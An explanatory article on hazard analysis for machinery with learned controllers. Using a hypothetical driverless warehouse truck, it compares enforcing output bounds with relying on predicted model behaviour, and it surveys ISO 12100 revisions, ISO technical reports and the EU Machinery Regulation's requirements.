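# Hazard analysis for machinery with learned controllers: bounding outputs and predicting behaviour

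## Machines, learned controllers and two ways to analyse them

In hazard analysis, engineers work out how a machine could injure people, how severe and how likely the injuries would be, and what to change in the design. The method was developed for machines whose makers could write down what every part was supposed to do. Some machines now use a learned controller, a trained model that turns sensor data or instructions into commands for the machine, and nobody has a full written description of that component.

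A hypothetical driverless truck, described here in round figures, carries pallets through a warehouse where people also walk. A learned controller reads the truck's cameras and laser scanners and sets its speed and steering. The truck and its load have a combined mass of 1,000 kg. The truck's intended top speed is 2.0 m/s, but the drive can push it to 3.0 m/s. The guaranteed braking deceleration is 1.5 m/s², and the total reaction time, from the event that calls for braking to when the brakes take hold, is 0.3 s.

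The truck's drive can reach a speed 50% higher than its intended top speed. Because kinetic energy is ½mv², the truck would carry 4,500 J into a collision at that speed, compared with 2,000 J at its intended top speed.

### Risk and the order of work

The general method for machinery comes from ISO 12100, a standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The published edition dates from 2010. *Safety of machinery* (ISO, 2025), the October 2025 draft of its replacement, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a "circumstance in which a person is exposed to at least one hazard". The moving truck is a hazard even when nobody is near it. A hazardous situation begins when a worker steps into its aisle, and harm occurs only if the truck hits the worker. Risk combines the probability of harm with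 its severity.

These definitions look settled, although the standard is still in draft. Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026), a preview from an Italian technical publisher, shows the same wording in the next draft, on which ISO opened a twelve-week ballot in July 2026. Other bodies define harm more broadly. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) includes damage to property and the environment, whereas ISO 12100 covers only harm to people. Under the ISO definition, a truck that ruins a pallet of goods but hurts nobody has caused no harm.

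The ISO draft prescribes five steps in a fixed order. Designers first set the limits of the machine, which are the uses, space, time and other conditions for which they design it and assess its risk. For the truck, these would include who walks in the aisles, how wide the aisles are, how long the brakes last and whether the floor stays dry. The limits also cover foreseeable misuse, such as a worker riding on the load. The draft also includes limits on the use of AI and gives the type of training data as an example.

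Next the designers identify hazards over the machine's whole life, from transport to scrapping, both when it works as intended and when it malfunctions. They then estimate the risk of each hazardous situation from the severity of the possible harm and its probability. The probability depends on how much people are exposed, how likely a hazardous event is, and whether anyone could still get out of the way. The fourth step is to evaluate whether the risk needs reducing, and the fifth is to reduce it. The designers then repeat the process, because a remedy can create a new hazard. For example, a truck that brakes harder may throw its load.

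Under two rules on risk estimation, designers must consider the most severe harm that can realistically occur, even if its probability is not high, and should not presume that a machine's risk is low because it has had few or no accidents.

Risk reduction has its own fixed order, the three-step method:

1. Inherently safe design removes the hazard or shrinks the risk through the machine's own features. For the truck, that could mean a motor and gearing that cannot exceed 2.0 m/s.
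2. Safeguarding adds guards or protective devices where design cannot do enough, for example a scanner that stops the truck when somebody stands in its path. Complementary measures such as an emergency stop belong to the same step.
3. Information for use tells people about the risk that remains, through instructions, warnings and training.

ISO uses this order because features built into a machine tend to stay effective, while even well-designed safeguards can fail or be bypassed, and users may ignore instructions. Only the first step can eliminate a hazard. A warning sign in the aisle therefore cannot replace a speed limit that the makers could have built into the truck.

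### Safety functions and performance levels

Many safeguards depend on a control system. The ISO draft defines a safety function as a function of the machine whose failure can immediately increase risk. IFA (2017), a guide from the occupational safety institute of the German accident insurers, lists common safety functions for electric drives, including "safely-limited speed", which prevents a drive from exceeding a set speed. On the truck, such a function would monitor the wheel speed and intervene above 2.0 m/s, whatever the rest of the control system commanded.

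The companion standard ISO 13849-1 governs how designers specify and build these functions. According to *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary by DGUV, the German accident insurers' federation, the specification of each function must state what triggers it, how it must react, the safe state it must reach and the time it may take. The specification must also state how often the machine will need the function. Each such occasion is called a demand, and the standard covers functions with more than one demand a year.

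A safe state is a condition in which the machine presents no unacceptable risk. For the truck it is usually standstill. Standstill is not always enough. On the paper-cutting guillotine in a DGUV worked example, stopping the knife halfway down would not free a trapped hand. If the operator lets go of either hand control, the function must interrupt the cut, and springs then return the knife and the clamping bar to their upper position.

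ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels (PL), from a to e, to grade how reliably each safety function must work. Each level corresponds to a range of PFH, the function's average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. The ranges DGUV gives for the 2023 edition are the same as those IFA printed for the previous edition. The right-hand column converts them into average intervals between dangerous failures.

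| Performance level | PFH (per hour) | Average hours between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | at least 10⁻⁵, below 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| b | at least 3 × 10⁻⁶, below 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to about 333,000 |
| c | at least 10⁻⁶, below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 333,000 to 1 million |
| d | at least 10⁻⁷, below 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million |
| e | at least 10⁻⁸, below 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million |

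A million hours is about 114 years of continuous running, so a single truck at PL d would run for more than a century, on average, between dangerous failures of the function. A fleet of a hundred trucks at the weak end of that range would be expected to have roughly one such failure a year.

Designers can find the level a function needs by following a decision tree called the risk graph, which IFA explains. They judge whether the injury would be serious or slight, whether people are near the hazard often or seldom, and whether those people could avoid it. For example, a thousand-kilogram truck can injure somebody permanently, and workers cross its path all day. If they could usually step aside at the truck's intended speed, the function needs PL d; if they hardly ever could, it needs PL e. A product standard for that kind of machine may set the level instead.

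The PFH covers the whole chain from sensor through logic to the parts that switch the drive, and is the sum of their contributions. Suppose a speed sensor, a logic unit and a brake control each have a PFH of 4 × 10⁻⁷. Each would qualify for PL d alone, but together they have a PFH of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is only PL c.

A low PFH is not enough to reach a performance level. DGUV explains that designers must also guard against systematic failures, which are mistakes present from the design stage onwards, such as software errors. PFH is based on component lifetimes, redundancy and self-tests, so it does not measure how often a trained model misreads a camera image. DGUV also notes that the software section of ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for AI.

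### What training changes

A learned controller gets its behaviour from examples or from practice. In supervised learning, as the National Academies describe it, developers supply data paired with correct answers (such as images labelled "pedestrian") and the algorithm fits a mapping from one to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and learns a policy, which is a rule that maps observed states to control actions. The truck might use both, with a vision model trained on labelled images and a driving policy trained in simulation to deliver quickly and avoid collisions. In both cases, the rule that connects the camera image to the wheel command comes from training, and no engineer writes it. The rule is spread over a large set of numerical parameters.

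The training data in effect serve as the specification. The National Academies point out that this specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. Between the examples, safety depends on smoothness, the assumption that an input between two training examples will get a response between theirs, but some algorithms do not reliably behave that way. Models can also learn the wrong rule from correct data. One system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

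A frozen model stops learning when the customer takes delivery. Its parameters then stay fixed, so the same input produces the same output, apart from any randomness the developers built in. Its error rate can still rise or fall when its surroundings change, and new lighting or unfamiliar work clothes may be enough. Engineers use the term distribution shift for this mismatch between the training data and later data. The National Academies illustrate it with a robot whose success at grasping objects fell drastically after changes to the scene or to the shape of its gripper.

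A model that keeps learning adjusts its parameters in service. The truck that an assessor examined in March may respond differently to the same scene in June, and two trucks that left the factory identical can come to behave differently. Many products will fall between fixed and continually learning models, with a frozen model that the maker replaces from time to time. The National Academies regard repeated data collection and retraining as a requirement wherever machines keep encountering unfamiliar things. Each release is then a new model, but the evidence for it was gathered on earlier ones. The ISO draft requires validation of remote software updates that can affect safety.

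The same draft lists "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of AI among the causes of malfunction, a phrase whose scope in European law is disputed. One of the draft's examples is a false-negative rate above an acceptable limit. A frozen model could exceed that limit after the warehouse changes, so the wording does not clearly separate the two cases.

### Why a written specification no longer yields the failure modes

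Conventional failure analysis starts from what each part is for. In a failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part can fall short of its specification and trace what the machine would then do. ISO similarly defines a failure as a "loss of ability to perform as required". The draft also tells designers to always consider components whose predominant failure mode is known in advance. One example is a truck brake that springs close and electric power holds open, so that the truck stops if the power fails.

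Now suppose the truck does not slow down for a worker kneeling beside a pallet, although no wire has broken and no line of code contradicts a requirement. The model has computed what its training led it to compute. The engineers could call this a failure in the conventional sense only if they had a requirement like "recognise every person" in a form they could check against the network, and the National Academies say it is unclear how to write one. Existing methods of formal proof certify resistance only to narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large networks, so the engineers have to rely on testing.

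Ordinary software also has incomplete specifications, so the difference is partly one of degree. But an engineer can usually read an ordinary program and work out what it will do with an unusual input. With a large network, the engineer would have to find the failure modes by experiment and could not tell when the list was complete.

Engineers understand the physical end of the chain much better. Whatever goes on inside the model, the truck can only do what its motor, steering and brakes allow. It can start unexpectedly, go too fast, turn the wrong way or fail to stop. Engineers can work out the physical consequences from quantities they can measure, such as mass and braking.

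### Two approaches

Engineers can respond in two ways, and the difference lies in where they look for their assurance.

The **output-bounded approach** is hazard analysis that assumes the learned controller may output anything and relies on separate means to limit the effect. The analyst works out the worst the machine can do, whatever the model commands, and what keeps that tolerable. This requires knowing which commands the model can send and which parts of the machine they reach, but nothing else about the model. The analyst's main work is to understand the machine and its surroundings, and to show that the limiting means are separate from the model. For the truck, the analysis has to assume 3.0 m/s unless something other than the learned controller enforces 2.0 m/s.

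The **behaviour-based approach** to hazard analysis relies on evidence of what the learned controller will do in given conditions and how often it will err. The analyst asks whether the model makes dangerous errors rarely enough in the conditions it will meet. To answer this, the analyst must know what data the model was trained on, which conditions the tests covered, how often the model erred in them, and how closely the warehouse resembles them. An analyst might accept 2.0 m/s because the model has kept to it throughout testing, but would then have to argue that it will continue to do so.

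If the maker retrains the truck's controller, a bound that is truly separate from the model still holds, provided the new model has no new way to act on the machine. Evidence about the old model's behaviour may not apply to the new one, so the analyst must show that it does or gather new evidence. If the model keeps learning in service, the analyst must keep repeating this work.

ISO advises designers of all machinery to put resources into reducing risk rather than into "absolute precision in risk estimation". That advice fits bounding better than predicting, but a bound helps only where somebody can name a limit that keeps people safe and still lets the machine do its work. A designer can also use both approaches on one machine. The truck, for example, could have an enforced speed limit and still depend on its model to recognise a worker in the aisle. "Bounding" and "predicting" are descriptive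 labels, not terms defined by a standard.

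## How standards treat controllers with and without limits

The 2010 edition of ISO 12100 has no guidance on learned controllers. ISO/TC 199, the committee that maintains it, published guidance in January 2021 in the six-page ISO/TR 22100-5. As a technical report, it contains advice but no requirements. ISO notes in it that machine learning "has not been a subject of machinery safety until now". The European Committee for Standardization (CEN, 2022) adopted the text unchanged, and ISO still lists the 2021 edition as the published one.

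TR 22100-5 covers machinery whose learning systems are designed to act within specific limits. ISO excludes systems "designed to act beyond specified limits that can result in unpredictable effects", as well as AI inside safety systems, such as a safety-related sensor. A truck whose planner picks routes and speeds inside a marked area, up to 2.0 m/s, falls within this scope. A planner with no stated top speed appears to fall outside it, as does a camera model that the truck relies on to detect people.

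The wording of TR 22100-5 describes what the designers intended, so it is unclear whether the document covers a machine whose intended limit is not enforced. Suppose the truck's developers penalise speeds above 2.0 m/s during training, but nothing else holds the truck to that limit. They have designed the planner to stay within it, but the planner can still command 3.0 m/s. TR 22100-5 covers this truck on a generous reading, but not on a strict one that requires an enforced limit. The strict reading fits ISO 12100 better, because the general method has designers analyse malfunctions as well as intended operation, so they would have to consider 3.0 m/s in any case.

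The exclusions mean only that ISO gives no advice in this text on machines that have controllers without limits. ISO does not forbid those machines here or exempt their makers from the ordinary risk assessment.

### A sprayer, a laser cutter and a guided vehicle

ISO illustrates its advice with machines that makers were already selling or developing. One example is a herbicide sprayer with many cameras and a neural network that distinguishes crops from weeds and sets the dose at each nozzle. An ordinary sprayer applies the same amount everywhere. ISO concludes that the learned version needs no additional safety measures, because the operator sits in a cab with filtered or pressurised air.

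That conclusion holds whatever the network outputs, because even a network that mistook every crop for a weed would only open every nozzle, as an ordinary sprayer does. The argument also requires that no nozzle can deliver more than the ordinary dose. It covers only the operator, and the risk to somebody standing in the field would need a separate analysis, with or without AI.

The laser cutter is a harder case because it keeps learning. It cuts parts from sheet metal and lifts them out with more than 2,500 suction cups, while 180 pins push from the other side. If a part sticks, the machine tries another way, as often as necessary. Each failure followed by a success produces data, which a central process compares, and the results are sent to other machines of the same type. A cutter's behaviour can therefore change after delivery because of jams at other factories.

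ISO again requires no additional measures, because guards keep people away from the cutting table. A guard that stops a hand from reaching the pins does so however the pins move, including in ways nobody has seen yet. The designers would still have to check that the pins cannot start another attempt while a worker has the guard open to clear a jam.

In both examples, ISO asks whether the learned function creates a hazard or worsens an existing one, compared with the same machine without that function. Continual learning does not by itself make a machine fail this test.

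The automated guided vehicle, a driverless truck much like the one in the running example, does fail it. The vehicle optimises its own navigation, has no fences or light curtains around it, and meets people at random places. ISO works through the steps of ISO 12100 for this vehicle and for one without AI.

| Step | Vehicle without AI | Vehicle with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Use limits | Predetermined routes | Variable routes and speeds, optimised for distance, known surroundings and obstacles |
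| Space limits | Range of movement and interaction with people both determined | Movement varies inside a predetermined boundary; interaction with people inside it is undetermined |
| Time limits | Wear of parts such as brakes is predictable | Wear varies and is only partly predictable |
| Speed | Determined | Variable within predetermined limits |
| Hazard | Collision with people or obstacles | The same |
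| Sources of collision risk | Speed, acceleration, mass, shape, load, braking capability | In addition: higher speed, higher acceleration, sudden changes of direction, movement where there is too little clearance |
| Risk reduction | Guards | Sensors that detect people and slow, stop or reroute the vehicle; a detection field that adjusts to speed and position; a speed at which contact does no harm |

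The two vehicles differ in where they drive as well as in whether they use AI. The vehicle without AI mostly drives on routes separated from its surroundings, and the vehicle with AI drives among people. Much of the added risk comes from removing the separation. An ordinary program that chose routes through occupied workplaces would need the same detectors, and a learning vehicle behind a strong enough fence would resemble the laser cutter.

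The additional sources of collision risk are still a useful checklist, because an engineer can measure and limit each of them without knowing anything about the model. The row on wear is easy to overlook. If a planner drives fast and brakes late because that is efficient, the brakes will wear out sooner, and the truck's guaranteed deceleration of 1.5 m/s² holds only while the brakes are in good condition. The maker would have to set the inspection interval for the hardest use the planner could cause, or have the truck measure its own braking.

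### How far "completely" reaches

ISO concludes that ISO 12100 can "completely" address the risks AI brings to machinery if designers address them according to the intended use and the boundaries the manufacturer has set. This condition makes the claim close to true by definition, because an ordinary assessment can describe all the risks of a machine that stays within the right boundaries. Choosing those boundaries and keeping the machine within them is difficult, and ISO's report offers little on this beyond the vehicle example.

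In that example, detection of people replaces the guards. If the detector misses someone, the only remaining protection is a speed low enough that contact does no harm. A truck that carries 2,000 J of kinetic energy at its intended top speed would have to give up most of that speed to meet this condition. The vehicle is therefore only as safe as its detector, and the report's scope does not allow the detector to contain AI.

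Whether a conventional detector is enough depends on the task. A laser scanner measures distances and cannot tell a worker from a pallet, but it does not have to if the truck stops for both. If the truck must approach a pallet to lift it while keeping well away from anyone kneeling beside it, it needs a system that recognises people. The obvious candidate is a trained model, and using one takes the truck out of the scope of TR 22100-5.

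ISO also estimates only the risk of collision, so the table has no entry for a sudden turn, which can throw a load off the forks without the truck touching anybody. The method of ISO 12100 could cover this hazard, but the example does not show a complete analysis.

### Grading AI by its role in a safety function

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covered AI inside safety functions in another technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted its text without deviations in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report concerns functional safety, the part of a machine's safety that depends on its safety functions and similar measures working correctly. According to the report, mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

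TR 5469 covers AI that performs a safety function, AI that engineers use to develop one, and conventional safety functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe. The last of these is the output-bounded approach, described in different words. TR 5469 deals only with safeguarding, the second step of the three-step method, and has no method for using AI in the other two steps, inherently safe design and information for use.

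ISO and IEC grade each application along two scales. The usage level, from A1 to D, describes how closely the AI is involved in the safety function. The technology class, from I to III, describes how well engineers can show that the AI has the properties a safety function needs:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the technology with existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify further requirements and methods that would achieve the necessary risk reduction.
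- **Class III:** existing standards do not work, and no known methods fill the gap.

Parts of one component can fall into different classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network can belong to class I, since reviewers can check them like other software, while the trained network itself more likely belongs to class II or III. The class depends largely on whether anyone understands the underlying relationship. A short formula fitted to correct the truck's brake-pressure sensor for temperature describes known physics, so an engineer can check it against theory, but no such theory exists for how a person appears in a camera image.

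The full scheme is as follows.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Class I | Class II | Class III | When the AI may learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | In a safety-relevant system, where it can make decisions automatically | Existing standards | Appropriate set of requirements | No known method | During development only |
| A2 | In a safety-relevant system, where it cannot make decisions automatically, e.g. diagnostics | Existing standards | Appropriate set of requirements | No known method | During development only |
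| B1 | Only a development tool; the resulting function can make decisions automatically | Existing standards | Appropriate set of requirements | No known method | During development only |
| B2 | Only a development tool; the resulting function cannot make decisions automatically | Existing standards | Appropriate set of requirements | No known method | During development only |
| C | Not part of the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Existing standards | Appropriate set of requirements | No known method | During development only |
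| D | Not part of the safety function and has no impact on it | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards | Also in service |

The "appropriate set of requirements" differs by level. Engineers assemble it from existing risk reduction concepts and from the report's chapters on testing, architecture, process and the weaknesses of AI. These weaknesses include poor transparency, complex surroundings that nobody can specify exactly, deliberate attacks and immature technology. Engineers choose what to use from these chapters, so two teams could assemble different sets for the same network.

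The class III column is empty at levels A1 to C because engineers know of no set of properties and methods that would sufficiently reduce the risk from class III technology. To accept a safety function, an assessor needs a list of properties it must have and a way to show that it has them. Engineers can keep testing class III technology, but they have not agreed on how much testing is enough.

The table's entry of "no method" for class III is somewhat circular, because networks are put in that class when nobody has a method for them. The entry is best read as a record of what engineers knew in 2024, and ISO and IEC qualify it with the words "at the time of publication". A new method would move some networks into class II. Assessors may also disagree about which class a network belongs to today, and ISO and IEC present the scheme only as an example.

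At Level D, the AI has no impact on the safety function, so the safety argument doesn't depend on any property of the AI. The AI can therefore belong to any class and may keep learning in service. This requires a convincing demonstration that the AI is separated from the safety function. TR 5469 gives one example of a means of separation, a hypervisor, which is software that keeps programs on the same computer apart.

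### The truck's route planner in two designs

Suppose first that the truck has a conventional speed monitor and a conventional laser scanner, both separate from the learned planner. The planner proposes a route and a speed. The monitor acts on the drive when the speed exceeds 2.0 m/s, the scanner stops the truck when anything enters its field, and the planner cannot change the settings of either device. This arrangement looks like level D.

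The Bureau of Indian Standards text defines level C with an example of indirect influence, an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. The truck's planner does this constantly. If it keeps commanding 3.0 m/s, the monitor may have to act every few minutes, whereas a planner that stays within the limit might cause only a few demands a year. Its choice of route also affects how often people enter the scanner's field. On this reading the planner is at level C, and if its network belongs to class III, the table gives no method for it.

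That result would be strange, since the same report includes this arrangement in its scope. The analyst can probably avoid it by assessing the monitor and the scanner at the highest demand rate the planner could cause. No planner behaviour would then invalidate the assessment, and the claim of no impact becomes defensible. The definitions leave the border between C and D to judgement, so the analyst should write this argument down rather than just enter a D.

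The same argument has to cover every other way the planner could affect the safety functions. An overloaded planner could delay the monitor if they share a computer, and one fault could disable both if they share a power supply. Repeated stops triggered by the monitor also wear the brakes that the scanner relies on.

If the maker drops the scanner and lets the planner's own camera network recognise people and slow the truck, recognising people becomes part of a safety function. The network's decisions take effect automatically, so it is at level A1. The maker is no longer allowed to let it learn in service. The developers can argue for class II if they can state the properties the network needs, such as a maximum rate of missed people under given lighting, and name methods for showing that it has them. Otherwise it belongs to class III.

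Keeping the speed monitor in this design does not change the grade. The monitor limits how hard the truck can hit somebody, but the truck still depends on the network to stop in time.

Even if both trucks use identical networks, each retraining changes part of the safety function only in the truck without the scanner.

### The revision of ISO 12100

Neither technical report is binding. ISO 12100 has more weight, since more than 500 other machinery standards refer to it, according to the *Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual report of the safety principles committee at DIN, the German standards body. The current revision began as a small amendment, intended partly to align the standard with the new EU Machinery Regulation, but it has grown. CEN's members rejected the first draft and sent almost 900 comments. A majority of the voting members in both ISO and CEN supported the second draft of October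 2025, but it failed under both organisations' rules and drew nearly 400 more comments.

The known disputes have little to do with AI. DIN describes disagreement over the guards that designers must fit around moving transmission parts. CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 'Safety of Machinery' Reaches Critical Stage* reports that European trade unions object to the term "tolerable risk" because the EU regulation uses "residual risk".

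The ballot on the third draft of the revised ISO 12100 ran until 12 October 2026. *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, by the risk assessment software maker IBF Solutions, describes the draft as essentially editorial, without major surprises. Even after a favourable vote, the draft would need more work before publication, and until then designers have the 2010 edition.

In its entries on AI, the second draft refers designers to TR 5469 for the limits on the use of AI and to TR 22100-5 for unintended self-evolving behaviour. Its clause on control systems adds systematic failures at the interface between AI and people to the causes of hazardous behaviour. On the truck, such a failure might be a display that shows "path clear" when the planner has only failed to detect anything.

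The third draft keeps the provisions on use limits and self-evolving behaviour, and IBF Solutions confirms that it still refers to TR 22100-5 for self-evolving behaviour. Certifico's preview of the draft lists both technical reports in the bibliography, not among the normative references, so designers need not follow them.

TR 22100-5 gives a designer less guidance than the reference to it implies. It never uses the phrase "self-evolving" and has no section on malfunction. It can supply the comparative test, a template for setting limits and the checklist of collision risks, but it doesn't explain how to detect that a model has drifted, how far a model may change before the risk assessment is no longer valid, or what to do once the machine has exceeded its limits.

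The draft's reference to the ISO report is not necessarily contradictory, even though the report's scope excludes systems *designed* to act beyond their limits. Unintended behaviour is by definition not part of the design, so the report arguably still covers a truck planner that was meant to stay below 2.0 m/s but later starts to command higher speeds. For that truck, however, the report only repeats that the maker should have set limits. The draft also refers to the report for controllers that never had limits, which the report does not cover.

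Another requirement in the second draft is more useful, although it does not mention AI. ISO requires designers to build control systems that limit the movements of the machine, its parts and its loads to safe design parameters, such as range, speed, acceleration and deceleration. This applies however the commands are generated. If the truck's safe design speed is 2.0 m/s, its control system has to prevent it from going faster, and a planner that usually stays within that limit does not obviously meet the requirement.

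The learned controller is itself part of the control system, and the requirement does not say that a different part must enforce the limit. Another passage, in the second draft, came closer to this by requiring designers estimating risk to identify where safety-related functions are not separated from other machine functions. IBF Solutions reports that the third draft deletes this passage. It concerned people who bypass safeguards through software, so ISO may not have had learned controllers in mind when it removed it. However, a claim to level D depends on whether safety-related functions are separated from the others.

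### Functional safety standards and standards for particular machines

ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification on AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which can contain requirements, unlike a technical report. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group from the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC subcommittee on functional safety is drafting it. Part 1 is to contain the requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, it covers the same uses as TR 5469, including conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. Engineers are to apply it together with existing functional safety standards. Part 2 will give guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*.

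Part 3 will contain worked examples and discuss in general terms how security threats can affect safety. It has reached the committee draft stage, and the comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project record in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. If the series succeeds, it could replace the vague "appropriate set of requirements" for class II with requirements that an assessor can check. It is less clear whether the series will offer anything for class III. BSI lists unpredictable behaviour and the difficulty of validating AI decisions among the problems the series examines.

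The specification will have to work alongside IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. TR 5469 uses definitions from the 2010 edition of that standard. Part 3 of IEC 61508 covers software and is written for developers who start from a specification and work towards code. Learning-based development works differently, so TR 5469 includes an annex on which software requirements still make sense for AI. The 2010 edition of Part 3 mentions AI once among its recommended and discouraged techniques, as a means of correcting faults, and discourages its use above the lowest of the four safety integrity levels. That entry concerns software that repairs its own errors, so it does not apply to a learned planner outside the safety function.

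Standards for particular machines, which ISO calls type-C standards, can matter more in practice than any of these texts. Where a type-C standard deviates from ISO 12100, it takes precedence. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, and ISO 17757 covers earth-moving and mining machines. In TR 22100-5, ISO mentions both as standards for autonomous and semi-autonomous machinery but does not explain how they apply to learned control. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, and ISO 18497 covers automated farm machinery.

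An "autonomous" machine in these titles does not necessarily have a learned controller. A driverless truck that follows an ordinary program is also autonomous, and a standard written for it may not cover how a trained model fails. But if the standard sets a maximum speed near people or a performance level for detecting them, that figure applies whether the truck's commands come from a program or a network. The analyst should therefore check such standards for a limit before deriving one from general principles.

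### Analysing an unconstrained controller

An unconstrained controller has no specified and enforced limits on its outputs or their effects, so TR 22100-5 offers no direct help with it. The analyst can still apply ISO 12100, starting from what the hardware permits, which for the truck is travel at 3.0 m/s, full steering in either direction, and a start at any moment. Designers must consider the most severe harm that can realistically occur, and nobody has shown that the planner will avoid these commands, so a milder assumption is hard to justify.

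The machine sometimes still passes. If the truck runs only in a locked aisle, behind barriers that can withstand a 4,500 J impact, and stops whenever a gate opens, the analyst does not need to know what the planner will do, for the same reason as with the laser cutter.

More often it will fail, and the maker then has to supply the missing limits as quantities that an engineer can measure. A conventional safety function outside the model enforces them. TR 5469 describes such supervision functions. Once the limits are in place, the controller is constrained, so the analyst can use the advice in TR 22100-5 and argue for level D.

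In the remaining case, nobody can state a limit that protects people and still lets the machine do its work. Safety then depends on the model's decisions, which puts the model at level A1. The maker has to freeze the model and try to show that it belongs in class II. A record of trouble-free operation is not enough, because ISO warns designers against inferring low risk from an absence of accidents. If the model stays in class III, the maker can still restrict how the machine is used, by keeping people out of its area, slowing it until contact is harmless, or fitting a control that lets the machine move only while a trained operator holds the control down. If the maker can accept none of these restrictions, these texts contain no method for showing that the risk is adequately reduced.

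## What European machinery law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, is law in every member state, unlike the ISO texts. It binds anyone who makes a machine to sell in the EU or to use there themselves. It replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027, according to BAuA's *The new European Machinery Regulation*, a page by the German federal institute for occupational safety. The EU corrected the regulation's dates in July 2023, so copies of the original version still show 14 January.

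Annex III of the regulation contains the mandatory health and safety requirements. A maker can meet them by following harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission has cited in the Official Journal. A machine that conforms to such a standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Makers may use other solutions but must then show in their technical file that these meet the requirements.

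### Duties for the control system

Annex III prescribes a risk assessment with the same five steps as ISO 12100. For a machine whose behaviour changes, the assessment must also include hazards from "an intended evolution of its fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" if the maker could foresee them when the machine went on the market. If the truck's planner keeps learning in service so that it can find shorter routes, the maker has to consider where those routes could lead, for example past packing tables where people stand with their backs to the aisle. Unintended drift falls outside this requirement, but the regulation still covers it, because errors in a control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations.

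The table sorts the main duties by what a maker would have to show. The last column is an interpretation, because the regulation doesn't classify duties as bounding or predicting. In the table, "self-evolving" means machines that have at least partly self-evolving behaviour or logic and can run at varying levels of autonomy.

| Duty | Machines | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Foresee hazards from the intended evolution of behaviour | Self-evolving | Prediction |
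| Prevent faults and errors in the control logic from leading to hazardous situations | All | Bound, unless the maker can rule out the errors |
| Set the limits of the safety functions and block dangerous changes to settings or rules | All | Both |
| Keep the machine within its defined task and movement space | Self-evolving | Bound |
| Make it possible to correct the machine at all times | Self-evolving | Both |
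| Record safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year | Self-evolving | Neither; the data are evidence for the authorities |
| Communicate to operators what the machine is going to do and why, where relevant | Self-evolving | Prediction |
| Enclose the working area, detect people and obstacles nearby, or both | Autonomous mobile | Bound for the enclosure; prediction for a learned detector |

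The regulation's plainest bound is that control systems must not make a self-evolving machine "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space" (Annex III, section 1.2.1). The manufacturer defines both, so the duty is only as strict as the definition. The wording doesn't cover speed. A truck travelling at 3.0 m/s in its own aisle is still within its movement space, so the manufacturer should include the 2.0 m/s speed limit in the task definition. Even without that limit in the definition, the control system must prevent hazardous situations in general.

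The wording does not require a separate device to enforce the limit, but test results in which the planner never left its area would be weak evidence of compliance, because the duty makes no allowance for an error rate. Where the state of the art puts an objective out of reach, EU law requires designers to come as close as they can. A manufacturer could hardly claim that this limit is out of reach, because an engineer can build a position check that works without the model.

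A maker can bound the safety functions by locking all their settings, but if it lets some settings change, it has to predict which changes are harmless. The rule expressly covers the machine's learning phase. If the truck could shrink its own scanner field to get through narrow aisles, the maker would need a strong argument that this never endangers anyone.

The duty of correction is vaguer. It must be "possible at all times to correct the machinery or related product" so that it stays inherently safe, but the text does not define correction. It could mean stopping the truck, restoring an earlier model or retraining. Retraining may take days, so "at all times" suggests something quicker. Somebody also has to notice that the truck needs correcting, which requires an expectation of how it should behave.

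The recording duty applies to software-based safety systems on a self-evolving machine, and the wording does not limit it to systems that learn. If the truck has a learning planner and an ordinary software speed monitor, the maker apparently has to record the monitor's decisions. The only permitted purpose of these data is to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request. All machines must also have a log of safety software versions, kept for five years after each upload.

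A driverless truck is also autonomous mobile machinery. Where relevant, such machinery must have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely monitor it, stop or start it, or move it to a safe position. The truck must not be able to run while this function is inactive. The truck's own control system must perform the safety functions, even when it is carrying out remote orders.

### Which machines need third-party assessment

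Manufacturers assess the conformity of most machines themselves. For some categories in Annex I, they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm that using a notified body is obligatory for everything in Part A of that annex.

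Part A has two entries on machine learning, one for safety components that a supplier sells separately and one for systems that a maker embeds in a machine. Both cover only "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". The notified body assesses the embedded system but not the rest of the machine. A maker who builds an already certified component into a machine does not need a second certificate for it.

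The maker can choose among three procedures. In the first, the notified body examines one example of the design, and the maker then checks that production matches it. In the second, the notified body approves and monitors the maker's whole quality system. In the third, the notified body verifies each machine individually.

A learned controller may need no outside assessment, because the requirement covers only those "ensuring safety functions". The European Union defines a safety function as one that serves to fulfil a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. The ISO definition omits the first condition. A route planner that suddenly commands 3.0 m/s increases the risk, so route planning could count as a safety function under ISO's definition. Under EU law it does not, as long as the planner's job is to deliver pallets and other devices protect people. If the maker relies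 on the planner to keep clear of workers, the planner serves a protective measure and the exemption no longer applies.

### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

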